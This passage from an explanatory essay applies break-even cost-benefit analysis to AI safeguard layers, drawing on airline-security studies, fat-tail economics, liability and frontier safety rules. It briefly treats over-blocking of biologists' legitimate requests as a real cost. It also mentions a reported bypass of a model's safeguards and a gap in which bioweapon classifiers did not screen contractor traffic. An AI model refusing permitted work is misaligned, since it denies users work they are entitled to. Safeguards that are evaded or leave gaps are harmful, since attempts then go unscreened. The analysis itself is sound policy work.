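As with airline security, an analyst who can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe can calculate how high it would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk prevented)

Suppose a layer costs $50 million a year and prevents 1% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. One percent of $1 trillion is $10 billion, and $50 million is 0.5% of that. The layer therefore pays for itself if the yearly probability of the catastrophe, with every other layer in place, is at least 0.5%, or once in 200 years. The folding cockpit barriers happen to have the same break-even rate.

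A decision-maker still has to judge whether 0.5% is plausible, but that is easier than estimating the probability, and they can break the question into smaller ones. With 20 serious attempts a year, 0.5% means that each attempt has about one chance in 4,000 of causing the catastrophe. Somebody who thinks the chance is nearer one in a million should reject the layer, and somebody who thinks it is one in 500 should add it.

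A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the probability is low. If the true probability were 5% a year, ten times the break-even rate, there would still be an 81% chance of four years without a catastrophe. It would take about 600 years without one to be 95% confident that the annual probability was below 0.5%.

The answer depends just as heavily on the size of the loss and the layer's effect. For the same $50 million layer, the break-even probabilities are:

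| Share of risk prevented | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |

Stewart and Mueller varied their inputs in the same way. Depending on the inputs, the cockpit barriers paid for themselves once the yearly probability of an attack reached a threshold between 0.1% and 4.5%. Air marshals needed a probability of at least 30%, even with the most favorable inputs. These thresholds don't overlap, so the barriers are the better purchase for any inputs within the ranges tested. A company comparing two AI safeguards could look for a gap like this before arguing about probabilities.

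Analysts can also require more than a 50% chance that a safeguard is worth its cost. In a study of airport body scanners, Stewart and Mueller found that there would have to be between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year to be 90% certain that the scanners were worth the money.

For AI, the weakest part of this calculation is the share of risk that a layer prevents. Few companies could show that a layer prevents even 1%. Suppose a company collects 1,000 attempts that got past all its other layers, and the new layer stops ten of them. The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the break-even probability lies between about 0.3% and 1%. Most companies will have far fewer such attempts. The share should also allow for displacement. If 45% of the benefit disappears because blocked attackers use another model, the break-even probability rises from 0.5% to 0.9%.

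### How much extra to pay for caution

The 0.5% threshold comes from expected value, which treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion. Many people would pay more than $10 billion to avoid the gamble. The British rule of gross disproportion allows for this by letting costs exceed benefits by a set factor. The yearly probability at which the layer passes falls to 0.17% with a factor of three and 0.05% with a factor of ten. The rule is simple, but it provides no basis for choosing three instead of ten.

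Economists have a more explicit way to represent risk aversion. They assume that losing a dollar hurts more when you have fewer dollars left. In one common version, removing a small risk is worth

1/(1 − x) times the expected loss

where x is the share of total resources that the disaster would destroy. Losing half of everything counts double, and losing 90% counts ten times. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year, so a $1 trillion loss is only about 3% of one year's output. Spread across the whole country, it would count for just 3% more than its expected value, and the break-even probability would fall only from 0.5% to 0.48%.

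Governments usually go by expected values, and Stewart and Mueller point out that the US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to use them in cost-benefit analysis. The reason they give is that governments and large companies can absorb losses that would bankrupt an individual. This argument is weaker if the loss falls mostly on one city, or on people who die, since nobody can share those losses evenly afterwards.

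*Homeland Security: A Case Study in Risk Aversion for Public Decision-Making* (Stewart, Ellingwood and Mueller, 2011) found that a very risk-averse decision-maker would be 48% likely to keep air marshals if the yearly probability of an attack was 1%. The result is a likelihood because the losses and the marshals' effect are uncertain. At that probability, and with the 2013 study's inputs, marshals would prevent about $5 million of expected losses a year and cost $1.2 billion. A decision-maker who is nearly undecided about spending 240 times the expected benefit is far more cautious than regulators normally are.

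So risk aversion alone is a poor reason to pay for a layer of safeguards against a $1 trillion loss. A better reason for caution is that the loss could be much larger.

### Worst cases and fat tails

Mueller has argued for two decades that governments spend too much on terrorism because they plan for the worst attack they can imagine. In their article, Mueller and Stewart describe many terrorists as unskilled and prone to mistakes, and treat September 11 as an exception that later attackers haven't come close to matching. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the underlying mistake probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people react to how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He also argues that precautions create risks of their own, so a rule of always avoiding the worst case can forbid both acting and doing nothing.

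Biology safeguards illustrate this second point. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a natural pandemic that costs $10 trillion, and that blocking biologists' requests slows vaccine work enough to increase those losses by 0.05%. The blocking then costs an average of $100 million a year, twice the budget of the layer in the example. A company that considers only the worst misuse of its model would miss this cost.

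Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argues the opposite in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He thinks people neglect extreme disasters because they have no experience of them and because politicians gain little by preventing something that probably won't happen during their term. In a form of break-even analysis, he divides what society spends on a danger by the loss it would cause to find the probability that the spending implies. He puts the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considers conservative. A $50 million layer that prevents 1% of a loss that large would pay for itself if the yearly probability of extinction were about one in 120,000.

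Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, added a mathematical argument in a 2009 paper on climate change. How much extreme outcomes matter depends on how quickly they become less likely as they get worse. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, and that each tenfold larger disaster is five times rarer:

| Loss | Yearly probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5% | $0.5 billion |
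| $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | $2 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.04% | $4 billion |

The rarest disaster accounts for more than half of the total, and adding a $100 trillion row would double the total again. Statisticians call this a fat tail. If each tenfold larger disaster were 20 times rarer instead, every row would add half as much as the one before, and the analyst could safely ignore the extremes. Weitzman showed that when people have little data about the worst outcomes and are risk-averse, the calculated expected loss can be infinite. The result of a cost-benefit analysis then depends on the largest loss the analyst chooses to include.

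William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this happens only under special assumptions about how fat the tail is and how much people dislike risk. Taken literally, the argument would also justify unlimited spending on every danger that might end civilization, and no society can spend without limit on several dangers at once. Sunstein is closer to Posner and Weitzman than the criticism of worst-case thinking suggests, because he accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided the precautions aren't too costly or dangerous themselves.

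Mueller's case is weaker for AI-assisted biological attacks than for bombs on airliners. The damage from one airliner bomb has a fairly clear upper limit, while an epidemic can keep spreading. His evidence that attackers are usually incompetent comes from a period when they had no expert to consult. The trials with novices don't show that models have made up for attackers' lack of expertise, but they are less reassuring in 2026 than they were in 2025. Ordinary expected values are good enough for most cybercrime, because losses are frequent and insurers can count them.

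A fat tail raises the value of all layers that prevent some of the catastrophic risk by the same factor, so a company still can't use it to decide which safeguards to buy. A layer that stops nothing the others miss is worth zero whether the loss is $1 billion or $600 trillion. A larger possible loss makes it more tempting to approve a layer on the chance that it helps, so the companies most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to insist on tests.

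### Whose money and whose risk

The same layer can be worth its cost to society but not to the company that pays for it. Suppose the yearly probability of the $1 trillion catastrophe is 1%, so the $50 million layer prevents $100 million of expected losses. The company is worth $300 billion, which is the most it can lose, and there is a 50% chance that courts would hold it responsible. The layer therefore saves the company only $15 million in expected losses. A company that considered only its shareholders would leave the layer out, even though society would get back $2 for every dollar spent.

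The layer also imposes costs on users. If it causes five million false alarms a year and each wastes $19 of somebody's time, users lose $95 million. The full cost is then $145 million, more than the $100 million benefit, and the break-even probability rises from 0.5% to 1.45%. The company would be right to reject the layer, although it would have ignored most of the benefit and most of the cost. If there were few enough false alarms, the same reasoning would lead it to reject the layer wrongly.

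Making companies liable for all the harm would help with moderate losses, but no company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its value. Regulators have therefore tried to influence what companies do before a catastrophe happens.

### What the rules require

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Union and California both rely on safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. A framework describes how a company identifies dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. The code also asks them to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, with a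 safety margin.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. One such fine would matter little to a company deciding whether to keep a $50 million layer, and bad publicity and lawsuits probably matter more.

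US federal policy has been less settled. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, which put laws like California's at risk. Six months later, the government used export controls against Fable 5. The export-control order gave Anthropic a far stronger reason to add a safeguard than a $1 million fine would have, but the government issued it in response to one reported bypass, and it set no general standard for how much risk a company may leave unaddressed.

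Rules based on company frameworks work only if the frameworks are specific. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more or less in practice.

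Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a stated limit, a company has nothing to compare the residual risk with, so it can't show that its safeguards are sufficient. It also can't use break-even analysis consistently. One team might approve a layer that breaks even at a probability of one in 1,000 while another rejects a layer that breaks even at one in 10,000, and nobody would have to explain which decision followed company policy.

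Several frameworks also judge risk relative to competitors' models, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards slip across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for assessing both its absolute risk and the risk it adds to what others have already released. Reporting both is sensible because the added risk can shrink while the absolute risk grows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the changes to its thresholds since the previous report, including the one for new biological and chemical weapons, so outsiders can at least see that a standard has changed.

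Even a specific commitment can fail in practice. The same report disclosed that Anthropic's biology classifiers had not run on traffic from contractors between May 2025 and April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). Contractors are probably much less likely than the public to include an attacker, so the added risk may have been small. But a gap in coverage can matter more than a classifier's accuracy. If a classifier catches 90% of the attempts it screens and a tenth of attempts never reach it, 19% of all attempts get through, compared with 10% under full coverage.
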